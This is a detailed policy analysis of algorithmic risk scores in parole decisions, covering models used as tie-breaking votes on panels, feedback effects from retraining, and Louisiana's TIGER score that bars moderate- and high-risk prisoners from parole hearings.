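Courts can most easily correct a board that skips a required step. The New York Appellate Digest's *Parole Board Should Have Used Risk Assessment Instrument* summarises a case in which an appeals court ordered a new hearing because the board had not used COMPAS. An empty reason is harder to challenge, especially if the law permits subjective reasons. Michigan's older statute permitted them, as the state's Supreme Court noted, so a finding that a prisoner lacked empathy could count as a reason to depart from a recommendation.

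A closed list of reasons prevents a board from relying on some stock phrases. Michigan's board can no longer deny parole to someone in the high band, whose offence falls under the 2018 amendment, for lack of empathy alone. But it can still deny parole because a release plan is inadequate, which leaves considerable room for judgment. To limit the use of this ground as a pretext, the law requires the board to explain the plan's defects in enough detail for the prisoner to correct them before his next review. A vague explanation would be easier to identify than under the old standard.

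Boilerplate reasons also do less damage if a recommendation works mainly by changing how much blame officials expect for their decisions. In Kentucky, a judge could override the recommendation in two words, yet it still changed many decisions. The duty to give reasons may matter more because it creates a record that someone departed from the recommendation than because of the quality of the explanation. Lawmakers can also look for patterns across many such records. If Michigan's denials for inadequate release plans doubled in a year while its other denials fell, lawmakers would have reason to ask whether the plans had become worse or the board had found a convenient reason to deny parole.

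## The prediction as a vote on the panel

Under a follow-or-explain rule, commissioners can still reject a recommendation by giving reasons. If the board counts the prediction as a vote, they lose that power in some cases, because the prediction can decide whether a prisoner is released when the commissioners disagree. No parole board appears to have given a model a formal vote, so the arguments about it rest on arithmetic, experiments outside parole and experience with advisory scores.

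A model could break ties on New York's two-member parole panels at little expense, but it may not be right often enough in cases where two people who read the file and met the prisoner disagreed.

### From a score to a vote

A vote has to be "grant" or "deny", so someone must choose a cut-off. For an outcome model, the cut-off is the highest risk that the board will accept. For a decision model, the natural cut-off is a 50 percent chance of parole. Either way, the vote doesn't show how far the prediction was from the cut-off. If the board accepts risks of up to 35 percent, predicted risks of 3 and 34 percent both become votes to grant.

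The panel's voting rule then determines what the extra vote can do.

| Panel and rule | Effect of the model's vote |
|---|---|
| Two commissioners; two of three votes decide | Settles every case on which the commissioners split |
| Two commissioners; a grant must be unanimous | Can block a grant that both commissioners support, but cannot produce one |
| Three commissioners; a grant needs three of four votes | Can block a 2–1 grant, but cannot produce one |

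Under the first rule, the model's vote cannot override the two commissioners when they agree, so at least one of them always supports the result. Under the other two rules, adding a model can only make parole harder to get.

The unanimity rule is the harshest. Suppose each commissioner is right 65 percent of the time and the model 70 percent, and that they err independently. Two commissioners deciding without the model would release 42 percent of the prisoners who ought to be released. Requiring the model's agreement as well would lower that to 30 percent, while raising the share correctly refused among those who ought to stay in prison from 88 to 96 percent.

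A cut-off can also imitate a voting rule. In *The hybrid confirmation tree*, a study of ways to combine human and machine judgements, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) point out that extreme cut-offs turn a majority of three into a rule for two. If the model always votes "deny", both commissioners must vote to grant, and if it always votes "grant", only one of them must. Pennsylvania's rule for certain offences, under which a single "no" prevents release, has the same effect as adding a third vote that is always "deny".

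Between these extremes, the cut-off determines how many prisoners a split panel releases. If panels had split over all 100 prisoners on the invented ten-point scale, the model's vote would release 70 with the cut-off at 7 points and 30 with the cut-off at 4.

### What the third vote adds

If two commissioners are each right with probability p, and independently of each other, both are right with probability p². They split with probability 2p(1 − p), since either of them could be the one who is right. A model that is right with probability q then settles the split. If its mistakes are also independent of theirs, the panel's accuracy is

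p² + 2p(1 − p)q

If each commissioner is right with probability p = 0.65 and the model with probability q = 0.70, both commissioners are right in 42.25 percent of cases and they split in 45.5 percent. The model's vote settles 70 percent of the splits correctly, which adds 31.85 percentage points, so the panel is right in 74.1 percent of cases. If a third commissioner as skilled as the first two replaced the model, the panel would be right in 71.8 percent of cases.

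The panel is also right more often than the model alone, which is right in 70 percent of cases. Two commissioners who agree are right 77.5 percent of the time (they agree in 54.5 percent of cases and are both right in 42.25 percent). If the model were more accurate than that, the model alone would beat the panel, because the commissioners would be wrong more often than right when they outvoted it.

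Real commissioners read the same file and talk before they vote, so they presumably split in far fewer than 45 percent of cases. A more general formula does not need independence. Since the model's vote changes nothing when the commissioners agree,

gain in accuracy = share of cases that split × (model's accuracy on splits − accuracy of the present tie rule on splits)

A board that hears 1,000 cases might tie on 100 of them. If the present tie rule gives the right result in 55 of those ties and the model would in 60, using the model to break ties would add five correct decisions, improving accuracy across all 1,000 cases by half a percentage point.

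The model's overall accuracy is a poor measure of this gain. A model that is right in 640 of the 900 agreed cases and 60 of the 100 splits is right 70 percent of the time overall, but only its accuracy on the splits affects the gain. Split cases are also likely to be harder for a model, because a record that two experienced readers disagree about probably contains conflicting signs.

The net figure can also hide larger gains and losses. Suppose the present rule denies parole in all 100 split cases, and 55 of the prisoners would be arrested if released. The present rule is then right in 55 cases. If the model's vote releases 35 people, of whom 20 stay out of trouble and 15 are arrested, it is right in 60 cases, counting the 20 successful releases and the 40 denials of people who would have been arrested. The gain of five is the 20 people no longer held needlessly minus the 15 arrested after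 release. A board that considers an arrest twice as bad as a needless denial would prefer the present rule.

Some states already have better tie rules than others. In California, when a panel splits, a majority of the board's 21 appointed commissioners decides the case. If that majority were right 83 percent of the time, as in the earlier example of Condorcet's theorem, replacing it with a model that is right 60 percent of the time would mean 23 fewer correct decisions per 100 splits, though it would spare the board the work of the review. A model can improve accuracy more easily in states where a split means automatic denial or another wait.

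The model's accuracy on split votes is hardest to measure where every split ends in denial. Because of selective labels, the outcomes needed for the test are all missing, at least until the prisoners leave prison some other way. California could more easily test a decision model by comparing its votes on past splits with the full board's rulings. That would show whether the model predicts the board's rulings, but not whether those rulings were right.

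### Condorcet's theorem and shared mistakes

The general argument for adding votes is Condorcet's jury theorem. In its classic form, if voters each have a better than even chance of being right and vote independently, a majority of them is more likely to be right than one member chosen at random, and the advantage grows with the size of the group. Laqueur and Copus note that later work relaxes the first condition, so that only the voters' average accuracy has to exceed one half. Poama, in *AI-assisted Penal Sentencing*, lists a further condition, that the voters share a goal.

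Members of a parole panel may often have different goals. Two New York commissioners could agree that a man convicted of murder is unlikely to reoffend but disagree about whether releasing him would play down the crime. An outcome model's prediction is irrelevant to that disagreement, yet counting it as a vote would settle the matter. Even if the model predicted arrests very well, the panel would have answered a legal question about respect for law with a forecast of arrest. A decision model's prediction is more relevant, but it gives the board's usual answer whether or not that answer was justified.

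Commissioners and models rely on much of the same record, so their errors are not independent. If a clerk has entered another man's robbery conviction in the file, both commissioners may overestimate the prisoner's risk, and so may the model.

Berger and colleagues represent this dependence with an opinion-leader model. One person decides, and each of the others either copies that decision with a fixed probability or judges independently. Copying, which need not be deliberate, stands for anything that makes people err together, including a shared source of information. The table shows results from their formulas for commissioners who are each right 65 percent of the time and a model that is right 70 percent of the time. Where judgements are linked, the probability of copying is 40 percent.

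| Who casts the third vote | All judgements independent | Commissioners linked, model independent | Commissioners and model all linked |
|---|---|---|---|
| A third commissioner | 71.8% | 67.5% | 67.5% |
| The model | 74.1% | 70.5% | 68.8% |

The middle column shows the best argument for giving a model a vote. When commissioners tend to make the same mistakes, a third commissioner adds little accuracy, and a model that makes different mistakes adds more. In the last column, the model is still 70 percent accurate overall but only 64 percent accurate when the commissioners split, and the panel is slightly less accurate than the model alone. A board choosing between two equally accurate models should therefore prefer the one whose mistakes least resemble the commissioners'.

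That counts against decision models, which reproduce the mistakes that most commissioners make. An outcome model can differ from the board's usual judgments, but it has other errors that come from arrest data.

### A test with re-arrest predictions

The experiment closest to a parole panel is part of a reanalysis by Berger and colleagues of six existing sets of human and machine judgements. In their procedure, which they call a hybrid confirmation tree, one person and a model judge the same case independently. If they agree, their shared judgement is the decision; otherwise, a second person decides.

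The tree nevertheless gives the same result as two people with the model as tie-breaker, provided that the order doesn't change anyone's judgement, because the side with two of the three votes wins in both arrangements. The tree takes less human work, however. With p at 0.65 and q at 0.70, the first person and the model agree in 56 percent of cases, so the tree needs an average of 1.44 human judgements per case. Two people with the model as tie-breaker always need 2, and three people, with the third called in only to break ties, need an average of about 2.46.

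The re-arrest data came from the case files of 1,000 defendants, 47 percent of whom were arrested again within two years. Another team had paid 400 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to predict re-arrest in 50 cases each. The analysis used the version of the files that left out race. The model was a regression with two predictors, age and the number of earlier adult crimes. Berger and colleagues trained it on 6,214 other cases, and its AUC was 0.72. They combined its prediction with those of every pair of people who had judged the same case.

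The hybrid was 2.3 percentage points more accurate than a majority of three people, with a 95 percent interval of 1.4 to 3.2 points. It also needed 44 percent fewer human judgements. The comparison used the threshold most favourable to the model, but the differences were stable when the researchers chose the threshold on some cases and tested it on others. Even majorities of 15 people did worse than the hybrid.

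Yet the model alone did better still, although it was only slightly more accurate than the average person. This is probably because the people and the model made many of the same errors. In the re-arrest data, the model's predictions were slightly closer to people's than people's were to each other's, while in the other five datasets people's judgements resembled each other's more than they resembled the model's. The hybrid also improved least on the human majority in the re-arrest data. For skin cancer diagnoses from magnified images, it improved accuracy by 10.4 points.

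These results show that the arithmetic can work on real re-arrest data, but they do not establish what would happen on a parole board. The online workers were not experienced commissioners, did not meet the defendants or discuss the cases, and predicted arrest without having to decide whether anyone should go free. A commissioner who learns something useful in the interview could be more accurate than these workers and make mistakes less like the model's, and the panel might then outperform the model. But a commissioner swayed by a prisoner's manner could be less accurate than a prediction based only on age and convictions.

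If a board copied the tree exactly, one commissioner and a model would also settle 56 percent of cases, at the accuracies above, without a second commissioner hearing the prisoner. New York's rule calls for at least two commissioners on a panel, so a board there could use the model only to break ties after two commissioners had voted. This would remove the need for a third commissioner but not a second.

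### Before or after the commissioners talk

A prediction that counts as a vote can influence the panel's decision twice if commissioners see it before they deliberate. It may change their own votes, and the board then adds it to the total. Showing it to them only after they have voted prevents it from affecting their judgement of that case.

Disclosing the prediction early can make the panel less accurate even while it makes each commissioner more accurate. The table describes a hypothetical panel in which each commissioner copies the model in some share of cases and judges independently in the rest. The model is still right 70 percent of the time, and the commissioners are right 65 percent of the time when they judge independently.

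| Share of cases in which commissioners copy the model | Accuracy of each commissioner | Accuracy of the panel |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 74.1% |
| One in five | 66% | 72.6% |
| Half | 67.5% | 71.0% |
| All | 70% | 70.0% |

Individual commissioners make better judgements when they copy the model's predictions, which are better than their own, but the panel as a whole gets worse because they are less likely to outvote the model when it is wrong. If they copied it in half of the cases, the board would have done better to hire a third commissioner of ordinary skill instead of using the model.

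Copying in about one case in five is plausible, because a judge who copied the recommendation 19 percent of the time and otherwise decided as before would produce the rise in agreement seen in the Dane County bail trial. The comparison is rough, since real people don't copy at random. Commissioners who followed the model only when they had learned little from the interview could do better than the table implies. But Berger and colleagues cite experiments in which people trusted bad machine advice and distrusted good advice, and a 2024 meta-analysis in which people working with AI often did worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

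Keeping the model's vote sealed until the commissioners have recorded theirs avoids this problem. It also lets the board judge the design by comparing the commissioners' own decisions with the model's vote. California commissioners deliberate in private, as Laqueur and Venancio report, so a transcript of the hearing could not show whether an early prediction had changed someone's mind. A sealed vote would make the records easier to interpret.

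If the prediction's vote stays sealed until the end, nobody can correct it in time. If a prisoner's score counts a robbery that someone else committed, an open vote would let the commissioners notice the error and ask about it in the interview, but a sealed vote may settle the case before anyone checks the score. The panel would also have to explain a result that one commissioner opposed and that the two had not reached by reasoning together. New York panels usually decide as soon as the prisoner leaves the room, so they would have little time to examine a prediction that arrived last.

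A compromise is to show commissioners, before the hearing, the facts used to calculate the score but not the score itself. They could check a robbery conviction, for example, against the court record without learning the vote based on the score. If they found an error, staff could recalculate the score before anyone saw that vote.

Deliberation can help or harm a panel's decisions, regardless of the model. Laqueur and Copus observe that it makes judges give reasons and test their ideas, but can also lead to groupthink. A commissioner who corrects a mistaken colleague makes the panel more accurate but the two votes less independent. It would be a mistake to forbid such conversations just to satisfy a theorem that assumes independent votes. A board could instead record each commissioner's initial view, let them deliberate, and reveal the model's vote only if they still disagree.

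### Relying on absent colleagues

Counting a decision model's prediction as a vote is like letting absent colleagues vote, except that these simulated colleagues never saw the prisoner. The prediction comes from applying patterns in rulings on other people to only the recorded facts about this prisoner.

Poama counts a 2017 working paper by Laqueur and Copus, *Synthetic Crowdsourcing*, among proposals for judges to consult the typical ruling in similar cases and adjust their own decisions to fit it. On that description, judges consider the prediction before ruling, but it is not counted as a vote. By 2020, Laqueur and Copus were recommending that courts use predictions to choose which finished decisions to review. In *Statistical Precedent*, Copus (2020) proposes much the same for the federal appeals courts, where an unusual ruling would go to judges outside the panel for comment. In both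 review proposals, people still make every decision on the merits.

Poama objects that such a model can undermine what makes it useful. If a judge believes that her colleagues' independent judgements, taken together, are more reliable than her own, she has good reason to move her sentence towards the predicted one. But every other judge has the same reason, and as they all do this over many cases, the pooled prediction reflects less independent judgement. Poama calls this epistemic free-riding, by analogy with people who use a public good without helping to pay for it. Although each judge acts reasonably, the court loses the independence that Condorcet's theorem requires.

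The objection concerns sentencing, but it applies readily to a panel. Sealing the model's vote only partly answers it. Commissioners would soon learn how the model tends to vote, and they would know that it will settle any disagreement, so they might read the file less carefully. In the first example, with the model right 70 percent of the time, a fall in each commissioner's accuracy from 65 to about 62 percent would cancel the model's whole advantage over a third commissioner. A commissioner worried about blame might even prefer a split, since the blame for a bad release would then fall partly on the model.

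Some evidence counts against the fear that reliance will grow. Virginia's judges gave less attention to their risk instrument over the years, and most studies of advisory scores have found that people often depart from them. However, those officials could remove a score's effect by ignoring it. The board still counts the model's vote when a commissioner ignores it, so experience with advice may understate how people would adapt to a vote. A board could check by withholding the model from a random tenth of hearings and comparing how commissioners voted, how long they deliberated and how often they split.

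Using an outcome model would weaken the objection but not remove it. The model learns from what parolees did, so commissioners who stopped thinking for themselves would not directly corrupt its data. But the panel could still lose their independent votes in the case before it.

### When a model learns from its own votes

Over time, giving a model a vote would also change the records that designers use to update it. Suppose a panel consists of two commissioners and a decision model, and each commissioner would independently vote to grant parole to a certain type of prisoner in 45 percent of cases. Both commissioners would vote to grant in about 20 percent of cases, both would vote to deny in about 30 percent, and they would split in about 50 percent. The panel would therefore grant parole to about 20 percent of these prisoners if the model's vote is "deny" and about 70 percent if it is "grant".

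The designers retrain both versions of the model on the panels' rulings. The first version learns that such prisoners have a 20 percent chance of parole and still votes "deny", while the second learns that they have a 70 percent chance and still votes "grant". Both versions would appear to predict the board well, even though the commissioners are the same people with the same views in both cases.

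The effect could also outlast a change in those views. Suppose commissioners become more lenient and each would now vote to grant in 60 percent of these cases. With the model's vote still at "deny", panels would release only the 36 percent of prisoners for whom both commissioners voted to grant. A model retrained on those rulings would vote to deny again, even though each commissioner now favoured release in most cases. The model's vote would change only if each commissioner voted to grant in more than 71 percent of cases, because panels would then release over half of these prisoners.

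Laqueur and Copus call this danger technological–legal lock-in, a term they take from the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof. Human bias can weaken as social norms change, but an algorithm may preserve the old norms. They argue that screening avoids this problem because people still decide the merits, so a model retrained on recent rulings follows their changing views. This argument does not apply to a model that helps make the rulings.

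The best remedy for a voting model is to retrain it on the commissioners' own votes, recorded before they saw the prediction. In the example, a model trained on those votes would reflect the 60 percent straight away, and its vote would change to "grant". This requires boards to keep each commissioner's vote, not just the panel's result. It also depends on the commissioners not having learned to vote like the model, which is another reason to hold some hearings without it.

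An outcome model has a different problem, because it learns only from people who leave prison. If it overestimates the risk of a certain type of prisoner and its vote keeps them in, the board cannot see that they would have been arrested less often than predicted. If it underestimates the risk of another type, they are released, and the board can use their arrests to correct the model. The errors that remained after each update would therefore tend to be mainly those that keep people in prison. Cases in which both commissioners granted parole over the model's "deny" would supply some of the missing outcomes, but those prisoners might differ from the ones who divided the panel, because two people had judged them safe. To learn about split cases directly, the board would have to release some prisoners whom the model's vote would have kept in prison.

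## Scores that decide who may be considered for parole

When a score decides who may be considered for parole, staff apply the cut-off before any hearing. Commissioners then see only the prisoners who pass it, whereas they still see every case when a prediction counts as a vote. They never read an excluded prisoner's file or interview him, so they cannot notice if his score is wrong, and no record shows what they would have decided.

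Since August 2024, Louisiana has used risk scores to decide who may be considered for parole. The news organisations ProPublica and Verite News investigated the law in 2025. Seven national experts on criminal justice told ProPublica that no other state uses risk scores to automatically rule out large parts of its prison population from parole.

### A tool for choosing treatment

The Louisiana score comes from TIGER, short for Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry. Researchers at Louisiana State University and the state corrections department built it with a $1.75 million federal grant, under a 2014 initiative to help states reduce their prison populations. Keith Nordyke, a lawyer who helped design it, told ProPublica that it was meant to give the people at highest risk extensive addiction counselling, therapy and job training.

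When a risk tool is used to allocate courses, a man wrongly rated as high risk only takes a course he did not need. If the same rating rules out parole, the mistake can keep him in prison for years longer. A cut-off that works for allocating courses may therefore be unsuitable for deciding who gets a hearing.

The department began using the scores in parole decisions in 2018. According to LSU's own account, *Justice Reinvestment* (2021), the designers had 15 years of data on more than 100,000 people released from Louisiana prisons. Many of these people presumably left by law rather than by the board's choice, because Louisiana prisoners can earn earlier release through good behaviour ("good time"). Selective labels should therefore be less of a problem than in New York, except for people serving life, who have no such release date.

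LSU reports that TIGER is at least 80 percent accurate, compared with 62 percent for the 13-question checklist it replaced, but does not define accuracy. If accuracy means the share of correct predictions, then predicting that nobody will return to prison would be 58 percent accurate, given the five-year return rate of 42 percent that LSU reports. By that measure, the old checklist was barely useful and TIGER is a real improvement. But these are the developers' figures, and no independent validation appears to be public. Judging a score that decides who may be considered for parole also requires knowing how many people at the moderate level reoffend, as a share of that group, which overall accuracy does not show.

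The old checklist rated the vast majority of prisoners as medium risk, while TIGER rates most as low. LSU presented this as a way to get harmless people out of prison. How many people a "low risk only" rule excludes therefore depends on how the tool distributes people across its levels. The rule would have barred nearly everyone under the old checklist. In 2025, about 13,000 people, nearly half of the state's prisoners, had a moderate or high TIGER rating, although not all of them would otherwise have been eligible for parole.

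### Facts that a prisoner cannot change

TIGER's inputs include a prisoner's crimes, work history, age at first arrest, any marijuana-related convictions and any past parole revocations, according to ProPublica. ProPublica reports that past parole violations count heavily, but does not give the points for each input. Prisoners may not know the points either. "We have no idea of how they come up with these scores," Calvin Alexander, one of the excluded prisoners, said in a dictated letter.

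The Congressional Research Service (2015) distinguishes static risk factors, such as age at first arrest, from dynamic ones, which can change, such as current age or education. Most of TIGER's known inputs are static, and ProPublica found none that reflect a prisoner's efforts to rehabilitate himself. But according to a board rule reproduced by Justia (2024), the assessment uses both kinds. These accounts could both be right, because some dynamic factors, such as current age, don't reflect rehabilitation, and the dynamic factors may be used for TIGER's separate rating of a prisoner's needs rather than for his risk level.

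Designers have a statistical reason to rely on criminal records, which cover everyone and predict new arrests fairly well, as the two-predictor model in Berger and colleagues' reanalysis showed. A completed course may be less informative, since some prisoners take courses mainly to impress the board. Relying on the past does little harm when a score is advisory, because commissioners can consider what it leaves out, but when the score decides who may be considered for parole, whatever it leaves out has no effect on that decision.

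On the invented ten-point scale from the first section, for example, the man with 6 points loses 2 when he turns 25, but the other 4 come from his past and are permanent. The low level ends at 3, so no course, job or clean record can get him a hearing.

Alexander was in a similar position. He was 70, nearly blind and in a wheelchair, and had served more than half of a 20-year sentence for drug offences. He had learned a trade, taken anger management classes and enrolled in drug treatment. Two months before his September 2024 hearing, prison officials wrote that his moderate score made him ineligible. His record included a parole violation for drinking and staying out past curfew after a 1994 drug conviction.

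Alonzo Allen had the same rating and a similar record in 2021, when the score was still advisory. His warden praised his work on his addictions, one commissioner asked whether the instrument might be wrong, and the board voted unanimously to release him. Nearly four years later, he was working as a truck driver and had not broken his parole conditions. One success does not prove the rating wrong, because many people rated moderate risk will stay out of trouble. Under the present law, Allen would not have had a hearing at which the warden could speak. His rating apparently reflected prison write-ups for contraband, including a pencil sharpener, so misconduct in prison may raise a score even though good work there cannot lower it.

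Megan Stevenson, one of the economists behind the Virginia sentencing study, objects to the inputs on grounds of race and class. Poorer people have had fewer chances to build a work history, and the racial gap in drug convictions partly reflects policing. Black people make up nearly two-thirds of Louisiana's prisoners, more than twice their share of the state's population. These facts give good reason to expect a racial gap in who may be considered for parole, but its size is unclear without a breakdown of the ratings by race.

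The score requirement also favours people with one grave crime over people with many lesser ones. Nordyke told LSU that none of the people convicted of second-degree murder in the designers' data had returned to prison. Whoever released them had probably chosen carefully, so the figure understates the risk of the group as a whole, but a tool trained on those data will tend to rate such people as low risk. A repeat drug offender like Alexander is more likely to be rated too risky for a hearing. Lawmakers wanted to keep violent people in prison, but the tool they chose may allow some of them a hearing while denying one to people who sold drugs.

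### One condition among several

Under the Louisiana Legislature's *RS 15:574.2*, the section of state code that governs parole votes, a low score is necessary for parole but far from sufficient. ProPublica therefore overstated the score's role when it wrote in 2025 that the score had become the "sole measure" of parole eligibility. Justia's *2020 Louisiana Laws* (2020) shows that most of the other conditions predate the 2024 law, though they previously served a different purpose.

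| Requirement | In 2020 | Since August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk score | Needed for release by two votes out of three | Needed for any release |
| No major disciplinary offence | For 12 months, for release by two votes | For 36 months, for any release |
| Pre-release programme and any drug treatment needed | For release by two votes | For any release |
| Education or job training | For release by two votes | For any release, with more ways to qualify |
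| Votes needed on a panel of three | Two if the prisoner met every condition and had no sex offence; otherwise three | Three |

In 2020, a moderate score raised the number of votes a prisoner needed from two to three, and Allen got three. The 2024 law made the conditions for the two-vote option compulsory and abolished that option, so low-risk prisoners were worse off too. Some prisoners had faced a stricter rule even earlier, since Justia's *2011 Louisiana Laws* (2011) already lists a low rating among the conditions of eligibility.

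The law provides ways around the other conditions, but not around the score. A prisoner needs the pre-release programme only if his prison offers it, and drug treatment only "as applicable". He can meet the disciplinary condition by behaving well for three years. But the statute has no exception for a prisoner whose score is wrong or out of date, or who has gone blind since he was scored.

The statute's text limits when the board may grant parole and does not mention who may have a hearing, but the corrections department checks the condition before a hearing. According to the Louisiana Board of Pardons & Committee on Parole's *2024 Annual Report* (2025), prisoners must meet the criteria on risk and discipline before the department deems them eligible. This is sensible, since a hearing that could not end in release would waste everyone's time, but it means that officials outside the board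 settle these cases. The head of the department also approves the risk instrument, so a new one that set its risk levels differently could make thousands of people eligible or ineligible without a vote in the legislature.

Even people who worked closely with the parole system could misjudge whom the law would affect. A few months before Alexander's letter came, Parole Project, a group that supports people leaving prison, published *Our Perspective on Louisiana’s 2024 Crime Special Session* (2024), an early statement assuring readers that people already eligible for parole would stay eligible.

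### How much of the fall is due to the score

In January 2026, ProPublica compared the two years before Governor Jeff Landry took office in January 2024 with the two years after.

| | Two years before | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parole hearings | 1,785 | 714 | −60% |
| People paroled | 858 | 185 | −78% |
| Share of hearings ending in parole | 48% | 26% | |

The Louisiana Board of Pardons & Committee on Parole's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) gives nearly the same totals, with 71 grants in 343 cases in 2024 and 114 in 391 cases in 2025.

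The 673 lost paroles reflect both fewer hearings and a lower chance of success at each. If hearings had fallen but the success rate had not, the board would have paroled about 343 people, so the missing hearings would account for 515 of the 673. If only the success rate had fallen, the board would have paroled about 463, and the missing hearings would account for the remaining 278. The missing hearings therefore account for between 41 and 77 percent of the loss, depending on which change one counts first.

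The score can explain only the missing hearings, and it is one of several causes. New commissioners spent the first months of 2024 in training and held no hearings until 20 March. At the earlier rate of about 74 hearings a month, a ten-week pause accounts for roughly 170 of the 1,071 missing hearings. The longer disciplinary condition excluded other candidates. The new law also makes many people convicted of violent or sexual offences wait five years after a denial, and some first offenders three, so fewer people return for another hearing. The number of candidates was already shrinking too, because a 2017 law had widened eligibility for non-violent prisoners and many of them had left by 2020.

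Between 1 August and 13 December 2024, the board cancelled at least 70 hearings because of the prisoner's score, which is the most direct evidence of the score's effect. That is about 16 a month, compared with an average fall of about 45 hearings a month over the two years, so the score may account for a third of the fall or more. The count is too low because it leaves out people who never got a hearing date, but some of the prisoners whose hearings were cancelled might have failed another condition anyway.

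The score probably doesn't explain the lower success rate. Excluding everyone with a moderate or high rating should leave the board with safer candidates, and a board that cared about risk would then release a larger share of them, but the share nearly halved. The likely reasons include the requirement of a unanimous vote and Landry's five appointees to the seven-member board. Two of the appointees voted for release in only about 21 percent of their cases, and a panel that must be unanimous can't grant parole more often than its strictest member votes for it.

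Tyrone Charles's hearing in July 2025 shows this effect. He had spent 30 years in prison for an armed robbery he committed at 20, and he must have had a low score to get a hearing. Two of the three commissioners voted to release him, which could have been enough in 2020. The third, Steve Prator, had been the local police chief when detectives investigated the robbery.

The timing supports this explanation, because much of the fall seems to have come with the new commissioners, before the law took effect. If the board granted about six paroles a month after the law took effect, as ProPublica reports, around 30 of its 71 grants in 2024 came in the last five months of the year. The other 41 or so came between late March and the end of July, at about nine a month, compared with an average of 32 a month in 2023. This estimate is rough because the figures come from two agencies that may count differently.

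In the same session, the Louisiana Legislature's *Act 6 (HB 9)* (2024) abolished parole, with a few exceptions, for offences committed on or after 1 August 2024. It has had little effect so far because hardly anyone who committed a crime after that date would have reached a parole hearing by the end of 2025. The law will matter more over time, and the gate will matter less because it applies mainly to people imprisoned for earlier offences, whose number can only shrink.

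### The case for the gate and the case against it

State senator Patrick McMath, who wrote the bill, told a committee that hopeless petitions were crowding out the prisoners who most deserved release, and that he wanted the system to run more efficiently. Barring prisoners by score does reduce the number of hearings. But ProPublica found that the number of cases had already fallen 40 percent between 2016 and 2023, so the board had less of a backlog problem than he suggested. The bill also did not put the most deserving prisoners first. According to the Louisiana Legislature's *Act 11 (SB 5)* (2024), the official digest of the law, the board must schedule hearings in the order applications arrive, as far as it can. A board could instead use the score to hear the best candidates first, without barring anyone.

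Landry instead argued that early release insults victims and that unreformed criminals kept coming back through a "revolving door". The board's chair, Sheryl Ranatza, said that the reforms would enhance public safety, and the board's 2025 report calls them the will of Louisiana's citizens. The appeal to the citizens' will does not depend on the score being accurate. A legislature may decide to allow less parole, and rationing it by risk level is at least less arbitrary than using a lottery.

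Critics reply that parolees were doing well before the change. Over five years, 22.2 percent of them returned to prison, against 40.3 percent of people who served out their sentences. The gap suggests that commissioners could identify safer candidates when people with moderate scores could still apply. It does not prove that parole prevents crime, because the people paroled were safer to begin with. Some former commissioners say that certain colleagues refused everyone with a moderate or high score even before the change. Others gave more weight to a prisoner's conduct and courses. Keith Jones, who served from 2018 to 2020, asked what the point of a parole board was if a score that a prisoner could not control overrode it.

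Prisoners may also behave worse if nothing they do can lead to parole. Alexander said that people around him had lost hope and turned to drugs and violence. This is one prisoner's account, and the disciplinary condition still gives people with low scores a strong reason to behave. That incentive disappears for people whose scores rule them out, though they can still earn good time.

Several legal scholars see a constitutional problem in applying the law to people already in prison. The Constitution forbids laws that increase the punishment for a crime after it was committed, and Sonja Starr of the University of Chicago argues that the chance of parole has traditionally been part of the sentence. No one seems to have tested this argument in a lawsuit over TIGER.

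Lawmakers have since amended the parole statutes but kept the low-risk condition, which was still in the section on votes after two amendments in 2025. The Louisiana Legislature's *Act 425 (HB 280)* (2026), in force since August 2026, made minor revisions to the rules for people who committed their crimes as juveniles, but they too must still obtain a low-risk rating.

### What the gate adds to a board's own refusals

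The effect of using a score to bar prisoners from parole hearings depends on whom the board would otherwise have released. Suppose a score cutoff bars 600 prisoners, 40 percent of whom would reoffend if released. Without the cutoff, the board would have heard all 600 cases and released 180 prisoners, 45 of whom would have reoffended.

| | Would reoffend | Would not reoffend | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
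| Board would have released | 45 | 135 | 180 |
| Board would have refused | 195 | 225 | 420 |
| All barred prisoners | 240 | 360 | 600 |

The gate prevents 45 failed releases and 135 successful ones, and only these figures, in the top row, measure its effect. It bars 240 future offenders and 360 people who would not reoffend, but the board would have refused 195 of the first group and 225 of the second anyway. Counting everyone barred would therefore overstate both the gate's benefit and its harm.

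Leaving aside the hearings it saves, the gate is worthwhile on these numbers only to someone who thinks a failed release is more than three times as bad as a needless refusal. That ratio rises as commissioners get better at identifying the people in a risky group who won't reoffend. If they had chosen their 180 at random, 72 would have reoffended and 108 would not, and the gate would have blocked only one and a half successful releases for each failure it prevented.

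Barring people from parole consideration because of their scores prevents fewer releases when the board rarely grants parole. If commissioners would have released only 20 of the 600, barring all of them prevents only 20 releases. Louisiana's rule may therefore have prevented fewer releases under the present board than it would have under the previous one. A future governor could appoint more lenient commissioners, but they would still be unable to hear these cases.

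The example also assumes that the 45 failures are prevented permanently. Many barred prisoners in Louisiana will still leave early on good time, and some will commit crimes after they do. But prisoners tend to become less dangerous as they age, so a delay of several years may prevent some crimes altogether, and it prevents any they would have committed during the delay. The financial cost is clearer, since a year in a Louisiana state prison costs about $37,000 and a year of parole supervision about $2,200.

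Since 2025 the board has reviewed information on prisoners whose scores bar them from parole but who are due for release on good time, and decided whether to set special conditions of supervision. If the board also recorded which of these people it would have paroled, researchers could test the gate by later checking how many of them returned to prison. The test would be imperfect, because the prisoners would be older by then, but it would supply some of the data missing from the top row of the table.

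### A gate with an exception

Under the First Step Act of 2018, the federal prison system also uses a risk score to help decide who may move early to a halfway house, home confinement or supervised release. The score, called PATTERN (Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs), sorts people into minimum, low, medium and high risk levels. The rules allow exceptions for people whose scores would otherwise rule them out. PATTERN does not control access to a parole board, because Congress abolished parole for federal crimes committed since November 1987.

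Under the First Step Act, federal prisoners earn credits by taking part in approved programmes and work. They get 10 days of credit for every 30 days of participation, and 5 more if they have stayed at the minimum or low risk level over two assessments. The Act excludes people convicted of certain offences. Others can earn credits at any risk level, but they normally need a minimum or low rating to use them. A prisoner with a higher rating can petition the warden, who may approve an early transfer after finding that the prisoner would not be a danger to society, has made a good-faith effort to lower his risk, and is unlikely to reoffend.

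PATTERN also differs from TIGER in what it counts. Criminal history and age matter a great deal, but so do recent misconduct and completed programmes, and staff recalculate the score during the sentence. A prisoner at the medium level may therefore be able to reach the low level, although someone with a long record may have too many fixed points to do so.

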